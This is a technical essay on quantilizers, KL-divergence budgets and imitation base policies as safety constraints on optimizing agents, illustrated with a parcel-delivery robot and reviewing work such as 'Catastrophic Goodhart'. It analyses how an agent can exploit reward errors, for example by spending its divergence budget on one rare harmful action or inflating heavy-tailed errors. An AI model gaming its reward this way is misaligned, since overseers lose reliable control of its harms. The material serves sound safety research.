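In the building with three options, holding the lift saves 120 seconds and costs 8, wedging the fire door saves 100 seconds and costs an unknown M, and calling the lift for each trip saves nothing and costs nothing. Suppose the couriers hold the lift in 5% of rounds, wedge the door in 1% and call the lift in the other 94%. A 0.1-quantilizer holds the lift in 50% of rounds, wedges the door in 10% and calls the lift in 40%. It saves 70 seconds on average, compared with the couriers' 7. Its expected cost is 4 + 0.1M, which is exactly ten times the couriers' 0.4 + 0.01M, whatever M is.

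The "cost" can also be the amount by which the stated reward overstates the true one. Carey shows that if the overstatement averages k over the base policy's choices, the quantilizer's true reward is at least its stated reward minus k/q. The same bound covers errors in a learned simulator, where the stated reward is the return the simulator predicts. Carey reports that Mishra and colleagues independently arrived at quantilization in 2017 while working on planning with such simulators.

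### Why no other rule does better

Any other rule that keeps expected cost to at most 1/q times the base policy's, for every non-negative cost function, also cannot make any option more than 1/q times as likely as the base policy does. Suppose it did so for some option a*, and let the cost be 1/π₀(a*) for a* and zero for every other option. The base policy's expected cost is then 1, and the rule's is π(a*)/π₀(a*), which exceeds the 1/q bound. If the base policy never takes a* but the rule sometimes does, raising the cost of a* raises the rule's expected cost without limit and leaves the base policy's unchanged, so no bound holds.

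Among the rules that stay within this limit on probabilities, the quantilizer has the highest expected stated reward. Any rule with a lower expected reward must give some probability to an option while a higher-scoring one is still below its limit. Moving a little probability from the lower-scoring option to the higher-scoring one raises the expected reward without breaking any limit. Repeating this until no such pair is left produces the quantilizer.

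The proof also shows that the largest density ratio is exactly the factor by which harm can increase in the worst case, which makes other designs easy to check. Many methods that combine rewards with imitation score each option by a weighted sum of the two. An agent that always takes the option with the best score puts all its probability on that option. If couriers choose it once in a million rounds, the agent may do a million times as much harm as they do. Carey points out that the loss has no limit when the options form a continuum, such as steering angles, because each angle has probability zero under the base policy.

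Another design draws at random from all options that score within 5% of the best. This is not necessarily mild. If those options together have a probability of one in a million under the base policy, the design also raises their combined probability a millionfold.

The quantilizer is the best rule only if the owner knows nothing more about the hidden cost. If the stated reward is inaccurate mainly for the very highest-scoring options, a rule that discards those as well as the low-scoring ones can have a better guarantee.

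### Choosing q

A smaller q raises the stated reward but also the possible loss, k/q. The owner can choose q to make the guaranteed true reward, stated reward minus k/q, as high as possible. In the three-option building, with k measured in seconds, the results are:

| Average overstatement k | Best q | What the robot does | Guaranteed seconds saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | Always holds the lift | 110 |
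| 3 | 0.06 | Holds the lift in 5 rounds out of 6, wedges the door in the other | 67 |
| 8 | 1 | Copies the couriers | −1 |

Each unit added to 1/q moves probability from the lowest option still in use to higher ones. The gain is the average amount by which the couriers' choices beat that lowest option, where choices that don't beat it count as zero. While the robot still sometimes calls the lift, this gain is 0.05 × 120 + 0.01 × 100 = 7 seconds. Once it chooses only between the lift and the door, the gain is 0.05 × 20 = 1 second. Optimizing harder is worthwhile only while the gain exceeds k.

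With k = 8, imitation has the best guarantee of any rule that uses the robot, but that guarantee is negative, so the owner would do better to leave the robot off if that is certain to do no harm. With k = 0, every option the couriers sometimes take is safe, so the robot can take the best one.

### Is a quantilizer only a weak optimizer?

Some critics argue that a quantilizer is an ordinary optimizer limited to sending a short message. Suppose q is 1/2ⁿ and the base policy favours strategies with short descriptions. There are about 2ⁿ strategies with n-bit descriptions, and the best of them has a probability of very roughly 1/2ⁿ under such a base policy. A quantilizer with that q should therefore do about as well as that best strategy.

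The argument also works in the other direction. Suppose a computer lists random draws from the base policy in a fixed order. One of the first 2ⁿ or so will probably be in the top 1/2ⁿ, and an optimizer can specify its position in about n bits. The output-limited optimizer and the quantilizer thus earn similar stated rewards, give or take a fixed number of bits. Someone who doubts that limiting an AI's output would make it safe should also doubt quantilizers.

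However, similar stated rewards don't imply similar hidden harm, and the comparison assumes a base policy that favours short descriptions. An optimizer that can send only one spot number for the whole round needs about 3.3 bits to say "Leave all ten parcels at spot one", and it blocks the fire door every morning. A 0.1-quantilizer over whole rounds also has 3.3 bits of selection, since 2 to the power 3.3 is about ten. But human couriers block the door once in ten billion rounds, so this quantilizer does it at most once in a billion. The human base policy gives very little probability to plans that people almost never carry out, even when those plans are easy to describe.

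The objection does apply to a quantilizer whose base policy is a random computer program, because "build a maximizer" could then be a fairly likely strategy. It also applies when q is tiny, such as 1/2¹⁰⁰, because the guarantee then allows so much extra harm that it is useless with almost any base policy.

### Quantilizing whole episodes

The proof for one decision doesn't depend on what the options are, so they can be complete policies. Suppose the owner has recorded the habits of 200 couriers. The robot ranks them by how much time they save on average, picks one of the fastest 20 at random, and copies that courier for the whole round. Each courier is at most ten times as likely to be picked as in a random draw from all 200. Every trajectory is therefore at most ten times as likely too, because its probability is the average of its probabilities under each courier, weighted by how likely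 that courier is to be picked.

This holds for rounds of any length and for harms that depend on the whole history, such as leaving ten parcels in the same place or waking the same resident three times. But the robot never saves more time than the best courier.

To do better, the robot could rank single rounds instead of couriers and aim for the best 1% of all the rounds the couriers have done. If the world responds predictably, a plan determines the trajectory, so the bound of 100 still holds. But this argument fails if chance affects the outcome, because the robot's plan then no longer determines which trajectory it gets.

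Suppose that at each of ten stops, the couriers try a side gate in one round out of ten. The gate is unlocked once in a hundred tries, and going through it saves several minutes. The best 1% of rounds are those in which some gate opened. At each stop, if no gate has opened yet, the robot tries the gate as often as the couriers did in those top rounds where no earlier gate had opened. If it reaches the last stop without success, it always tries the gate, because in every top round where the first nine gates hadn't opened, the last one did.

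The robot copies the attempts made in lucky rounds, but this doesn't make the gates any more likely to be unlocked. After every locked gate, it still behaves as if the round will be a lucky one. A round in which it tries all ten gates and finds them all locked therefore becomes about 91,000 times likelier than under the couriers, even though the robot aimed to select the top 1%. If ten attempts in a row set off an alarm, the bound of 100 offers no protection. The robot can avoid this by ranking policies by their average results, because each average includes the unlucky rounds.

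Sampling is also difficult, because a robot that simulates the couriers and keeps the top fraction q of rounds needs about 1/q simulated rounds for each one it can use. The robot can also draw N plans and carry out the best one. A plan can be chosen only if it is among the N draws, so it is at most N times more likely to be carried out than to come up in a single draw.

The computation required therefore rises with the permitted harm. Finding the plan that puts all ten parcels at the fastest spot would take about ten billion draws, and the guarantee would then allow ten billion times the couriers' harm. When the guarantee is useful, sampling is usually feasible, unless evaluating each plan takes a lot of computation.

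An agent that has to search more efficiently could train against an adversary, a second model that looks for costs the agent incurs often and the base policy incurs rarely. But a learned adversary can find only the cost functions it can represent and learn, so the protection no longer covers every possible harm.

### When harm adds up over states

Whole-episode quantilization protects against any combination of events, including many harmless ones. If the owner is willing to assume that harm adds up over the states the robot visits, the robot can optimize more by using a method called quantilal control.

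Let x(s) be the expected number of visits to state s per episode under the agent's policy, and x₀(s) the number under the base policy. Each visit to s has an unknown cost c(s), which is never negative. The only other thing the owner assumes is that the base policy's expected total, Σ x₀(s) · c(s), is at most k. Then

Σ x(s) · c(s) = Σ [x(s)/x₀(s)] · x₀(s) · c(s) ≤ k · (largest ratio x(s)/x₀(s)).

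The worst case reaches this bound if all the harm is in the state with the largest ratio, at k/x₀(s) per visit. If the agent visits a state that the base policy never visits, the worst case is infinite.

This gives a robust CMDP. To keep the worst-case cost within a budget d, the agent solves

maximize R(π) subject to x(s) ≤ (d/k) · x₀(s) for every state s.

With k = 0.5 and d = 5, for example, the robot may visit each state at most ten times as often as the couriers do. The uncertainty set contains infinitely many cost functions, but the agent needs only one constraint per state, because the worst case always puts all the harm in one state. These constraints are linear, so the owner can add them to the linear program for ordinary CMDPs and solve it in polynomial time. If harm also depends on actions, the agent needs one constraint per state-action pair.

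A memoryless policy is again enough, since only the occupancy measure matters, but it may need to depend on the step as well as the state. If episodes have no fixed end and steps are discounted by a constant factor, the policy doesn't need to depend on the step. The best policy usually has to be random, as in ordinary CMDPs. It also depends on where episodes start, because the couriers' visits do. For a memoryless base policy that doesn't depend on the step, the best guaranteed reward per step converges to a finite value as the discount factor approaches one.

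If the robot could choose any occupancy measure, the solution would be an ordinary quantilizer over states. But the robot has to pass through the hallway to get to the flats, so it can't spend all its time in the best tenth of states.

### What the state has to record

The constraint protects only against combinations of events that the state records. In the parcel example, the couriers use each of the ten spots equally often, and the first spot is by the fire door. In the table, the robot may visit each state up to ten times as often as the couriers do. In every row, the state also records how many parcels the robot has delivered.

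| What the state records | Seconds saved | How often all ten parcels may block the fire door |
|---|---|---|
| The spot of the latest parcel | 90 | Every round |
| The number of parcels at the fire door | About 83 | One round in a billion |
| The spot of every parcel | About 61 | One round in a billion |

In the first row, the robot leaves every parcel at the fire door, because the state doesn't distinguish the tenth parcel there from the first. In the last row, every final state corresponds to one complete trajectory, so quantilal control gives the same result as quantilizing whole rounds.

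The middle row is close to what MIRI calls targeted-impact quantilization, in which the designer requires the agent to have a low impact only in a specified domain. The robot leaves about three parcels at the fire door on average and the other seven at the next fastest spot. The state doesn't record that second pile, which could be blocking access to a gas meter. The owner doesn't have to say how harmful a blocked fire door is, but still has to think of recording what lies in front of it.

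Carey mentions another multi-step analysis, by Everitt and colleagues in 2017, of quantilization in ergodic environments. Roughly speaking, an agent in such an environment can always get from any state to any other, so where it starts hardly affects its long-run options. The agent can therefore quantilize over which states to spend time in.

Suppose a robot can stay in any of 100 places, and a faulty sensor in one of them always reports the highest reward. A maximizer stays there forever, while a robot that picks at random from the 20 places with the highest reported rewards ends up there 5% of the time. The base policy is a random choice among all 100 places, which is trustworthy if few sensors are faulty and no place is dangerous.

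### How the base policy can fail

The bound is a multiple of the base policy's harm, so it weakens as that harm builds up. Suppose the couriers do 0.01 units of harm per parcel on average. In a round of ten parcels, they average 0.1 units, and a 0.1-quantilizer over whole rounds averages at most 1. Over 1,000 parcels, the figures are 10 and 100. To guarantee an expected total of at most 5 units over T parcels, the owner needs a q of at least 0.002T. At 500 parcels, q must be 1, so the robot can only imitate the couriers. In longer episodes, even exact imitation exceeds the limit.

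The episode also has to be long enough to include the harm. If a robot quantilizes each morning separately, the bound applies only to single mornings, and damage that depends on a pattern over many mornings can grow by a factor of 1/q for each morning, just as it can when the robot quantilizes parcel by parcel.

In an extreme example of how ordinary steps can add up, a trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and its base policy is a coin toss. Unknown to its owner, another computer records a 1 for each sale and a 0 for each purchase, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting string as code. Whatever the trading program does, each trade is at most twice as likely as it would be under the coin toss. If costs were additive over the trades, the worst harm would therefore only double. But the right sequence could launch dangerous software, and a trading program that deliberately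 produced that sequence would make it 2 to the power of a million times as likely as chance would.

A program that quantilized each trade for profit would be very unlikely to produce that sequence, since profit has nothing to do with the hidden code. Quantilizing over the whole sequence would limit the probability of producing it to at most 1/q times the tiny probability that coin tosses would.

### When imitation or maximization is safer

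So far the hidden part of the true reward has only been harmful, but couriers may also do good that nobody wrote down. For example, some look in on elderly residents, which takes time, so the fastest tenth of rounds would include few such visits.

Carey therefore classifies problems by the range of the hidden reward, which is the true reward minus the stated one. In each case, the owner trusts that the base policy's average hidden reward is at least −k. The number m is a known limit on the hidden reward of any single option.

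| Hidden reward of an option | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never above m, but possibly very negative | Quantilizer | Its stated reward − k/q − (1/q − 1)m |
| Never below −m, but possibly very positive | Maximization or imitation, whichever guarantees more | Highest stated reward − m, or the base policy's stated reward − k |
| No limit in either direction | Imitation | The base policy's stated reward − k |

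With m = 0, the first row is Taylor's original guarantee. For larger m, her bound applies to the shortfall from m, which is never negative. The base policy's average shortfall is at most m + k, so the quantilizer's is at most (m + k)/q. Subtracting m gives a bound of (m + k)/q − m on the quantilizer's average loss through the hidden reward. Even a modest possible benefit weakens this bound a lot. With q = 0.1 and k = 1, the bound is 10 if m is 0 and 55 if m is 5.

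The argument for the second row is different. Let ρ be the smallest ratio π(a)/π₀(a) among the base policy's options. ρ is below one for any rule except exact imitation. The worst case puts a large benefit on the option with the smallest ratio and a loss of m on every other option. The benefit raises the base policy's average hidden reward to −k, but the agent takes that option less often than the base policy does, so its average is only −ρk − (1 − ρ)m.

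Any such agent behaves as if it imitated the base policy in a share ρ of its decisions and did something else in the rest. Its guarantee is therefore at most a weighted average of the guarantees for imitation and maximization, so it can't be stronger than the better of the two. A quantilizer that discards some options has ρ = 0, so it risks the same loss as a maximizer and usually gets less stated reward.

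In the three-option building with k = 3, suppose insurance limits any hidden loss to the equivalent of 40 seconds. Always holding the lift then guarantees 120 − 40 = 80 seconds, the quantilizer with q = 0.06 guarantees about 77, and imitation guarantees 4. If the possible loss is 1,000 seconds, only imitation of the three still has a positive guarantee.

As m grows without limit, the second row becomes the third, where any departure from the base policy could be disastrous. Two of the three tasks in Carey's experiments belong to the third row, so the quantilizers had no guarantee on those tasks.

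For a delivery robot, the first row is a reasonable model, because a blocked fire exit can do far more harm than a friendly visit does good. For a very capable agent with a broad task, any assumed limit on hidden benefits or hidden harms is much harder to justify, since even ordinary actions can have large and lasting effects. Without such a limit, only exact imitation has a guarantee, and it achieves no more than the people it copies.

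## What can be proved for a KL budget spent over an episode

A quantilizer over whole rounds limits how much more likely any trajectory can become, but the robot has to compare complete courses of action to use it. A budget on KL divergence from the couriers' behaviour also covers the whole round, and the robot can track it one step at a time. Developers of language models commonly train with a penalty on the same divergence. However, the budget limits the logarithm of the density ratio only on average, so it gives much weaker protection against rare disasters unless the owner knows how quickly the probability of a cost falls as the cost grows.

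### The divergence of a round adds up over its steps

A trajectory's density ratio is a product over its steps, so its logarithm is a sum. Averaging over the trajectories that the robot produces then gives the chain rule,

KL(whole trajectories) = E[ Σₜ log( π(aₜ | sₜ) / π₀(aₜ | sₜ) ) ] = E[ Σₜ KLₜ ],

where KLₜ is the divergence between the two policies' action probabilities in the state that the robot reaches at step t. The left side compares complete trajectories, and the right side is an expected sum of costs, one per step. The owner can therefore set a budget of d nats for the episode, as in a CMDP. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) uses the term "expected cumulative KL cost" for this sum.

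Copying the couriers uses none of the budget. If they choose an action half the time and the robot always does, the step uses log 2, or about 0.69 nats. Taking an action that the couriers never take makes the divergence infinite, so no finite budget allows it. For continuous actions such as steering angles, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, point out that the divergence grows without limit as the base policy's spread shrinks. If both policies are normal distributions with the same standard deviation, steering two degrees further left on average uses 2 nats when that standard deviation is one degree, and 200 nats when it is a tenth of a degree.

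Unlike the costs in an ordinary CMDP, this cost depends on the policy. The couriers leave one parcel in ten at the fire door. If the robot leaves one in five there, each parcel left there adds log 2 to the sum, but if it leaves all of them there, each adds log 10. The owner can't write such a cost into a table in advance, so the linear program no longer applies. But the expected total is still a convex function of the occupancy measure, so strong duality holds. Copying the couriers uses none of the budget, so the Lagrange multiplier is at most the largest reward the robot can gain over the couriers, divided by d.

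### From the budget to a penalty

Write β for the multiplier, which here is a price in seconds per nat. The robot then maximizes R(π) − β · KL, its expected reward minus a KL penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution for a single decision. Add a second multiplier μ to make the probabilities sum to one, differentiate with respect to π(a), and set the result to zero:

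R(a) − β · [log(π(a) / π₀(a)) + 1] + μ = 0.

Solving for π(a) gives the exponentially tilted policy,

π(a) = π₀(a) · e^(R(a)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Each extra β seconds of reward makes an option e times likelier relative to the others. A quantilizer discards every option below a cutoff, while the tilted policy keeps all of them and shifts probability smoothly towards the better ones.

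*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that the same formula applies to the complete texts of a language model. The paper interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Without the penalty, the best policy would produce only the highest-scoring text, even if the reward were entirely correct.

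A robot doesn't control how the world responds, so it can't tilt everything in this way. Instead, it tilts the probability of each action by the reward it can expect from then on, minus β times the divergence still to come. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for robots that plan ahead. Suppose that in the earlier side-gate example, an unlocked gate saves 300 seconds. Only one try in a hundred succeeds, so each try is worth three seconds on average. With β at 3.9, the robot tries the gate at about 19% of stops, compared with the couriers' 10%. Unlike the robot in the earlier example, it doesn't copy the attempts from lucky rounds.

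In the parcel example, a budget of log 10, or 2.3 nats, over ten parcels gives a β of about 3.9 seconds per nat. Under the tilted policy, the robot leaves 24% of its parcels at the fire door and saves 64 seconds per round. A 0.1-quantilizer over whole rounds has the same divergence and saves about 61 seconds. But the tilted policy leaves all ten parcels at the fire door in about one round in 1.3 million, 7,500 times as often as the couriers do. The quantilizer can do so at most ten times as often as the couriers.

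A fixed penalty on an ordinary cost could leave the lift robot indifferent between respecting its budget and exceeding it. KL penalties don't have this problem, because only one policy is best for each positive β. The owner can therefore use either a limit or a penalty with a suitable β, the two forms that *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023) describes. They differ when the reward is wrong. If an error credits some plan with an extra hour, a robot with a penalty of 3.9 seconds per nat will accept up to about 900 nats of divergence to follow that plan, while a budget of 2.3 nats would still limit it to 2.3 nats. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, note that developers often adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target, which is closer to a budget.

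### Many small changes or one rare action

Suppose the robot has a KL budget of ten nats for 1,000 parcels. It can spend 0.01 nats on each parcel, which is enough to raise the probability of an action from 50% to 57%. Or it can copy the couriers for 999 parcels and spend all ten nats on the remaining one, which is enough to take with certainty an action that the couriers take with probability e⁻¹⁰, or about once in 22,000 parcels.

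Spreading the budget evenly is best when all the steps are alike. For small changes, the extra reward grows with the square root of the divergence, so the first hundredth of a nat at each step adds the most reward. In the parcel example, 0.01 nats per parcel saves about 406 seconds in total. But suppose a faulty timer adds 3,600 seconds to the stated reward whenever the robot scans a label upside down, which couriers do for one parcel in 22,000. The robot then gains more stated reward by spending its budget on one such scan.

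An upside-down scan uses even less of the KL budget if it can happen at any time. Over 1,000 parcels, the couriers scan at least one label upside down with probability 4.4%. The robot can copy their behavior in those episodes, including the timing of the mistake. This uses log(1/0.044), or 3.1 nats, and leaves 6.9 nats for more upside-down scans.

The budget is also an average over episodes, so the robot can concentrate its divergence in a few of them. Kwa and colleagues show that raising an event's probability from q to a much larger but still small α requires roughly α · log(α/q) nats. A budget of 0.1 nats can therefore raise an event's probability from one in 22,000 to about 2%.

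A limit on every step prevents the robot from saving up its budget. The next table shows the highest possible probability of the one-in-22,000 action under a cap of 0.01 nats per step and under a total of ten nats over 1,000 steps.

| Limit | At one particular step | At least once in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the couriers exactly | 0.005% | 4.4% |
| 0.01 nats at every step | 0.3% | 95% |
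| 10 nats in total | 100% | 100% |

The cap on each step helps when an action is harmful only at certain moments, such as letting go of a heavy parcel while somebody is below on the stairs. It does little against an action that is harmful whenever it happens, because the robot has 1,000 steps in which to take it. The cap also weakens as episodes get longer, since 0.01 nats per step add up to 100 nats over 10,000 steps, while a total budget of ten nats stays fixed. A total budget also lets the robot use more divergence on the steps where it helps, whereas the cap reserves some for steps where the robot has nothing to gain. An owner who worries about both kinds of harm can impose both limits, since each is convex in the occupancy measure.

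### How likely a rare event can become

To find out what the budget guarantees about harms that nobody listed, take any event, such as a blocked fire exit, and sort trajectories by whether it happens. Merging trajectories into two groups can't increase the divergence. If the event has probability p₀ under the base policy and p under the robot's, then

p · log(p/p₀) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) ≤ d.

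Solving for the largest p gives the following limits:

| Probability under the base policy | Budget of 2.3 nats | Budget of 10 nats | Density ratio of at most 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 43% | 100% | 1% |
| One in a million | 20% | 76% | One in 100,000 |
| One in ten billion | 12% | 46% | One in a billion |

The limit falls slowly as the event gets rarer. A simpler but slightly weaker bound is p ≤ (d + 0.69) / log(1/p₀), so squaring p₀ only halves the bound. The couriers block the fire exit once in ten billion rounds, but a robot with a budget of 2.3 nats could block it in 12% of rounds. The tilted policy shows that the robot won't do so just to save a few seconds per parcel, but it might if an error in the stated reward gave a blocked exit a very high value.

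A cap on the density ratio limits the same sum of log ratios as the KL budget, but in every episode instead of on average. With a cap of 10, no episode's sum can exceed 2.3. With a budget of 2.3 nats, the sum can be about 12.2 in the 20% of episodes where the one-in-a-million event happens and slightly below zero in the others. The average limit in the lift example had the same weakness, since an average of five minutes allowed eight-minute blockages on most mornings.

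A KL budget therefore can't limit the robot's average harm to a fixed multiple of the couriers'. Suppose an event causes 1,000 units of harm and happens once in a million of the couriers' rounds, so their average is 0.001 units. With a budget of ten nats, the robot's average can reach 763 units, and the multiple grows without limit as events become rarer and more harmful.

### What the budget guarantees when large costs are very rare

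The budget gives a much better guarantee if the owner knows how quickly the probability of large costs falls. Let C be the total cost of an episode and E₀ the average under the base policy. For any η > 0, the Donsker–Varadhan bound is

E[C] ≤ ( KL + log E₀[e^(ηC)] ) / η.

The proof tilts the base policy's trajectory distribution by e^(ηC). The robot's divergence from this tilted distribution is KL − η · E[C] + log E₀[e^(ηC)]. A divergence can't be negative, so rearranging gives the bound.

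The exponential moment E₀[e^(ηC)] weights large costs so heavily that it is finite only if their probability falls at least roughly exponentially. Agrawal and Horel (2020), in *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics*, prove that KL divergence limits the change in the average of a non-negative cost if and only if this moment is finite for some η > 0. The next table gives the highest expected cost that a budget of ten nats allows for four distributions.

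| Cost per episode under the base policy | Base average | Highest average with 10 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, with standard deviation 2 | 10 | 19 |
| Exponential | 10 | 136 |
| 1,000 in one episode in a million, otherwise zero | 0.001 | 763 |
| Power law | 10 | No limit |

The exponential moment in the third row is finite but so large that the bound is of little use. The owner needs a figure for this moment and can't get one from the couriers' records if they contain no disasters.

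When costs are well behaved, a KL budget can give a much tighter bound than one that uses only the average cost. Suppose the noise from each of 1,000 parcels is independent and roughly normal, with a mean of one unit and a standard deviation of one. The couriers' total is 1,000 units on average. With a budget of ten nats, the robot's average total can't exceed about 1,141, because the increase is at most the total's standard deviation times the square root of twice the budget. The general guarantee for a 0.1-quantilizer would allow 10,000. The same calculation also limits the robot's gain, and it gave the saving of 406 seconds over 1,000 parcels.

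### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues consider a stated reward whose error has a heavy tail, meaning that large errors become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. They prove that some policies then achieve arbitrarily high stated reward with arbitrarily low divergence.

The proof works by moving a small amount of probability to very large errors. Suppose the base policy produces an error above t with probability 1/t³. To add at least ten units of error on average, the robot can raise the probability of an error above 1,000 to 1%, which uses about 0.15 nats. It can also raise the probability of an error above one million to one in 100,000, which uses about 0.0003 nats. The second option uses less because the required probability is inversely proportional to t, while the nats needed per unit of added probability grow only with the logarithm of t. Tightening the budget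 therefore doesn't help unless it is cut to zero.

Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models, where each new word is added to the text. If the true value of the texts has a light tail, then as the divergence goes to zero, the stated reward grows without limit but the true value gets no higher than the base policy's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem shows only that the improvement disappears, so such a policy needn't be worse than the base policy. It becomes dangerous when the actions with the largest errors also do the most harm.

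The theorem also doesn't show that training will find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that a fixed KL penalty leads to high stated reward and high divergence. If the divergence is capped, they expect little true improvement. They imagine an AI that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits an error, and how large that error is. Making the error larger raises the stated reward without using more of the budget, so the AI has little reason to spend any of it on quality.

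If the error and the true value are independent and both have light tails, the result is reversed, and the true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that it has no upper bound. Independence is a strong assumption. In a counterexample that uses a reward cutoff instead of a KL penalty, true value follows a standard normal distribution. Answers of ordinary value have normal errors with variance 4, and exceptionally good or bad answers have no error. The highest stated rewards then come almost entirely from ordinary answers, so raising the cutoff brings the true value back to its average.

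Quantilizers don't avoid this loss either. Apart from ties, a quantilizer chooses at random among all options whose stated reward exceeds a threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors have a sufficiently heavy tail and are independent of the true value, raising the threshold eventually leaves no improvement over the base policy. But for any fixed q, the quantilizer still limits non-negative harm to 1/q times the base policy's, however heavy the tail.

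To see whether heavy tails occur in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open-source reward models, networks that score a language model's answers. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. The highest-scoring text their search found was so unlikely that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, and doing so would raise the average score by less than 0.03. This is reassuring about those two models, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, and a light-tailed score doesn't guarantee a light-tailed error.

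A designer can also cap the stated reward, which rules out catastrophic Goodhart. Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can introduce other errors. For example, a trading program with a capped reward would have no incentive to account for huge gains and losses. The cap also doesn't limit the true cost, because a blocked fire exit is just as harmful when the robot earns only ten seconds for blocking it.

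### The penalty as an imagined adversary

A KL penalty also has an interpretation as protection against an adversary who changes the reward. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, describe exactly which changes it covers. Let Δ(s, a) be the amount by which the adversary lowers the reward for action a in state s, where negative values are increases. If in every state

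Σₐ π₀(a | s) · e^(Δ(s, a)/β) ≤ 1,

then the robot's expected reward after the changes is at least its original expected reward minus β times its divergence. The worst case is Δ = β · log(π/π₀), which lowers the reward most where the robot has increased an action's probability most.

In the worst case for the tilted parcel policy, the fire door spot earns about 3.5 seconds less and the slowest spot earns 5.5 seconds more. Every spot then earns 5.5 seconds, so the robot has no reason to change its policy. Under any change to the rewards that satisfies the condition, the robot earns at least 55 seconds per round.

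However, the condition is much stricter than a limit on the couriers' average harm. No allowed change can make an action worse by more than β · log(1/π₀(a | s)). With β at 3.9 seconds per nat, the limit is 9 seconds for a parcel at the fire door and 54 seconds for an action with probability one in a million. If the owner assumes only that the couriers' average harm is at most one second, the one-in-a-million action could do a million seconds of harm, and a quantilizer's guarantee still holds in that case.

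Brekelmans and colleagues credit parts of this interpretation to Ortega and Lee's 2014 work on single decisions and to Eysenbach and Levine's work on entropy bonuses. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proves that the best policy under a convex penalty is also a best policy for the worst-case reward that the penalty implies. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) shows conversely that planning for an uncertain reward amounts to adding a penalty. An owner who chooses a penalty therefore implicitly chooses an uncertainty set.

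All of these results assume that π₀ is the trusted policy itself. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that the protection is weaker when π₀ is only a learned imitation of that policy.

### Matching the divergence to what the owner knows

Using other measures of divergence requires different knowledge about the cost. Chi-squared divergence, written χ², is the average of (density ratio − 1)² under the base policy. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies assign to the same event. In the table, k is the base policy's average cost or an upper limit on it. The last two columns use the divergence of a 0.1-quantilizer that keeps exactly the best tenth of its options.

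| Divergence | What the owner must know about the cost | Highest expected cost | Value for the 0.1-quantilizer | Limit on a one-in-a-million event at that value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum density ratio ρ | Never negative, average at most k | ρk | 10 | 0.001% |
| χ² | Average at most k, variance at most σ² | k + σ√χ² | 9 | 0.3% |
| KL | log E₀[e^(ηC)] at most L for some η > 0 | (KL + L)/η | 2.3 nats | 20% |
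| Total variation V | Between 0 and B, average at most k | k + BV | 0.9 | 90% |

The first row is the quantilizer bound. The second is a form of the Hammersley–Chapman–Robbins bound from statistics, which Agrawal and Horel obtain as a corollary of their more general result. They also show that a limit on total variation doesn't bound the average of an unbounded cost. A cap on the density ratio also caps the other three divergences, so a quantilizer's owner can use whichever bound fits what they know. A limit on KL divergence doesn't cap the maximum ratio or χ².

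Bounds based on chi-squared divergence use a variance, which is easier to estimate than the exponential moment used with KL divergence, and Laidlaw and colleagues use chi-squared divergence to regularize agents in simulated environments. But it doesn't add up over a trajectory as KL divergence does. If the steps are independent, 1 + χ² multiplies from one step to the next, so a χ² of 0.01 at each of 1,000 steps compounds to about 21,000, whereas a KL divergence of 0.01 nats at each step adds up to only ten nats. With a χ² of 21,000, the variance bound allows the expected cost to rise by 145 standard deviations.

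## What goes wrong when the base policy is a learned imitation

The bounds for quantilizers and KL budgets use the exact probability that the couriers take each action. No owner knows those probabilities. At best, the owner has recordings of couriers at work and can train a model to predict what a courier would do next. The robot then has to stay close to the model instead of the couriers. Developers of language models do the same, because their base model only predicts what people write. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell) shows that an agent can stay close to a model that imitates people and still do things those people would never do.

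### Close to the imitator, far from the couriers

Suppose the couriers never wedge open the fire door, but the imitator gives this a probability of 1%. A robot that copies the imitator exactly has a KL divergence of zero from it, and the couriers' divergence from the imitator is only log(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats. But the robot's divergence from the couriers is infinite, because it sometimes does something they never do. The paper proves that the third divergence can be infinite however small the first two are.

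Training doesn't close this gap. An imitator trained by prediction incurs a large loss when it gives a low probability to something the couriers did, but only a small loss when it gives a 1% probability to something they never do. Training therefore reduces the couriers' divergence from the imitator, but the owner needs to limit the robot's divergence from the couriers.

The leftover probability also shrinks slowly. Suppose the imitator starts by treating every frequency of wedging as equally likely. After n mornings without a wedged door, it assigns a probability of 1/(n + 2) to wedging on the next one. After 10,000 mornings, the robot therefore needs 9.2 nats to wedge the door with certainty the next morning. With a hundred times as much data, it would need only 4.6 nats more.

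An imitator acting alone would seldom choose the options that have this leftover probability. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. The danger comes from adding an optimizer, which searches these unlikely options for the ones with the highest stated reward and uses its budget to make them likely.

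### The imitator in the theorem

A Bayesian imitator keeps a list of programs that might describe the couriers, each with a weight. Whenever a courier acts, the imitator multiplies each program's weight by the probability the program gave to that action, then rescales the weights so they add up to one. Its prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

The paper models the imitator as Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that no computer can run exactly. It considers every program that can make the required predictions and gives a program n bits long a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ. The imitator therefore favours simple explanations but rules out no computable pattern in advance.

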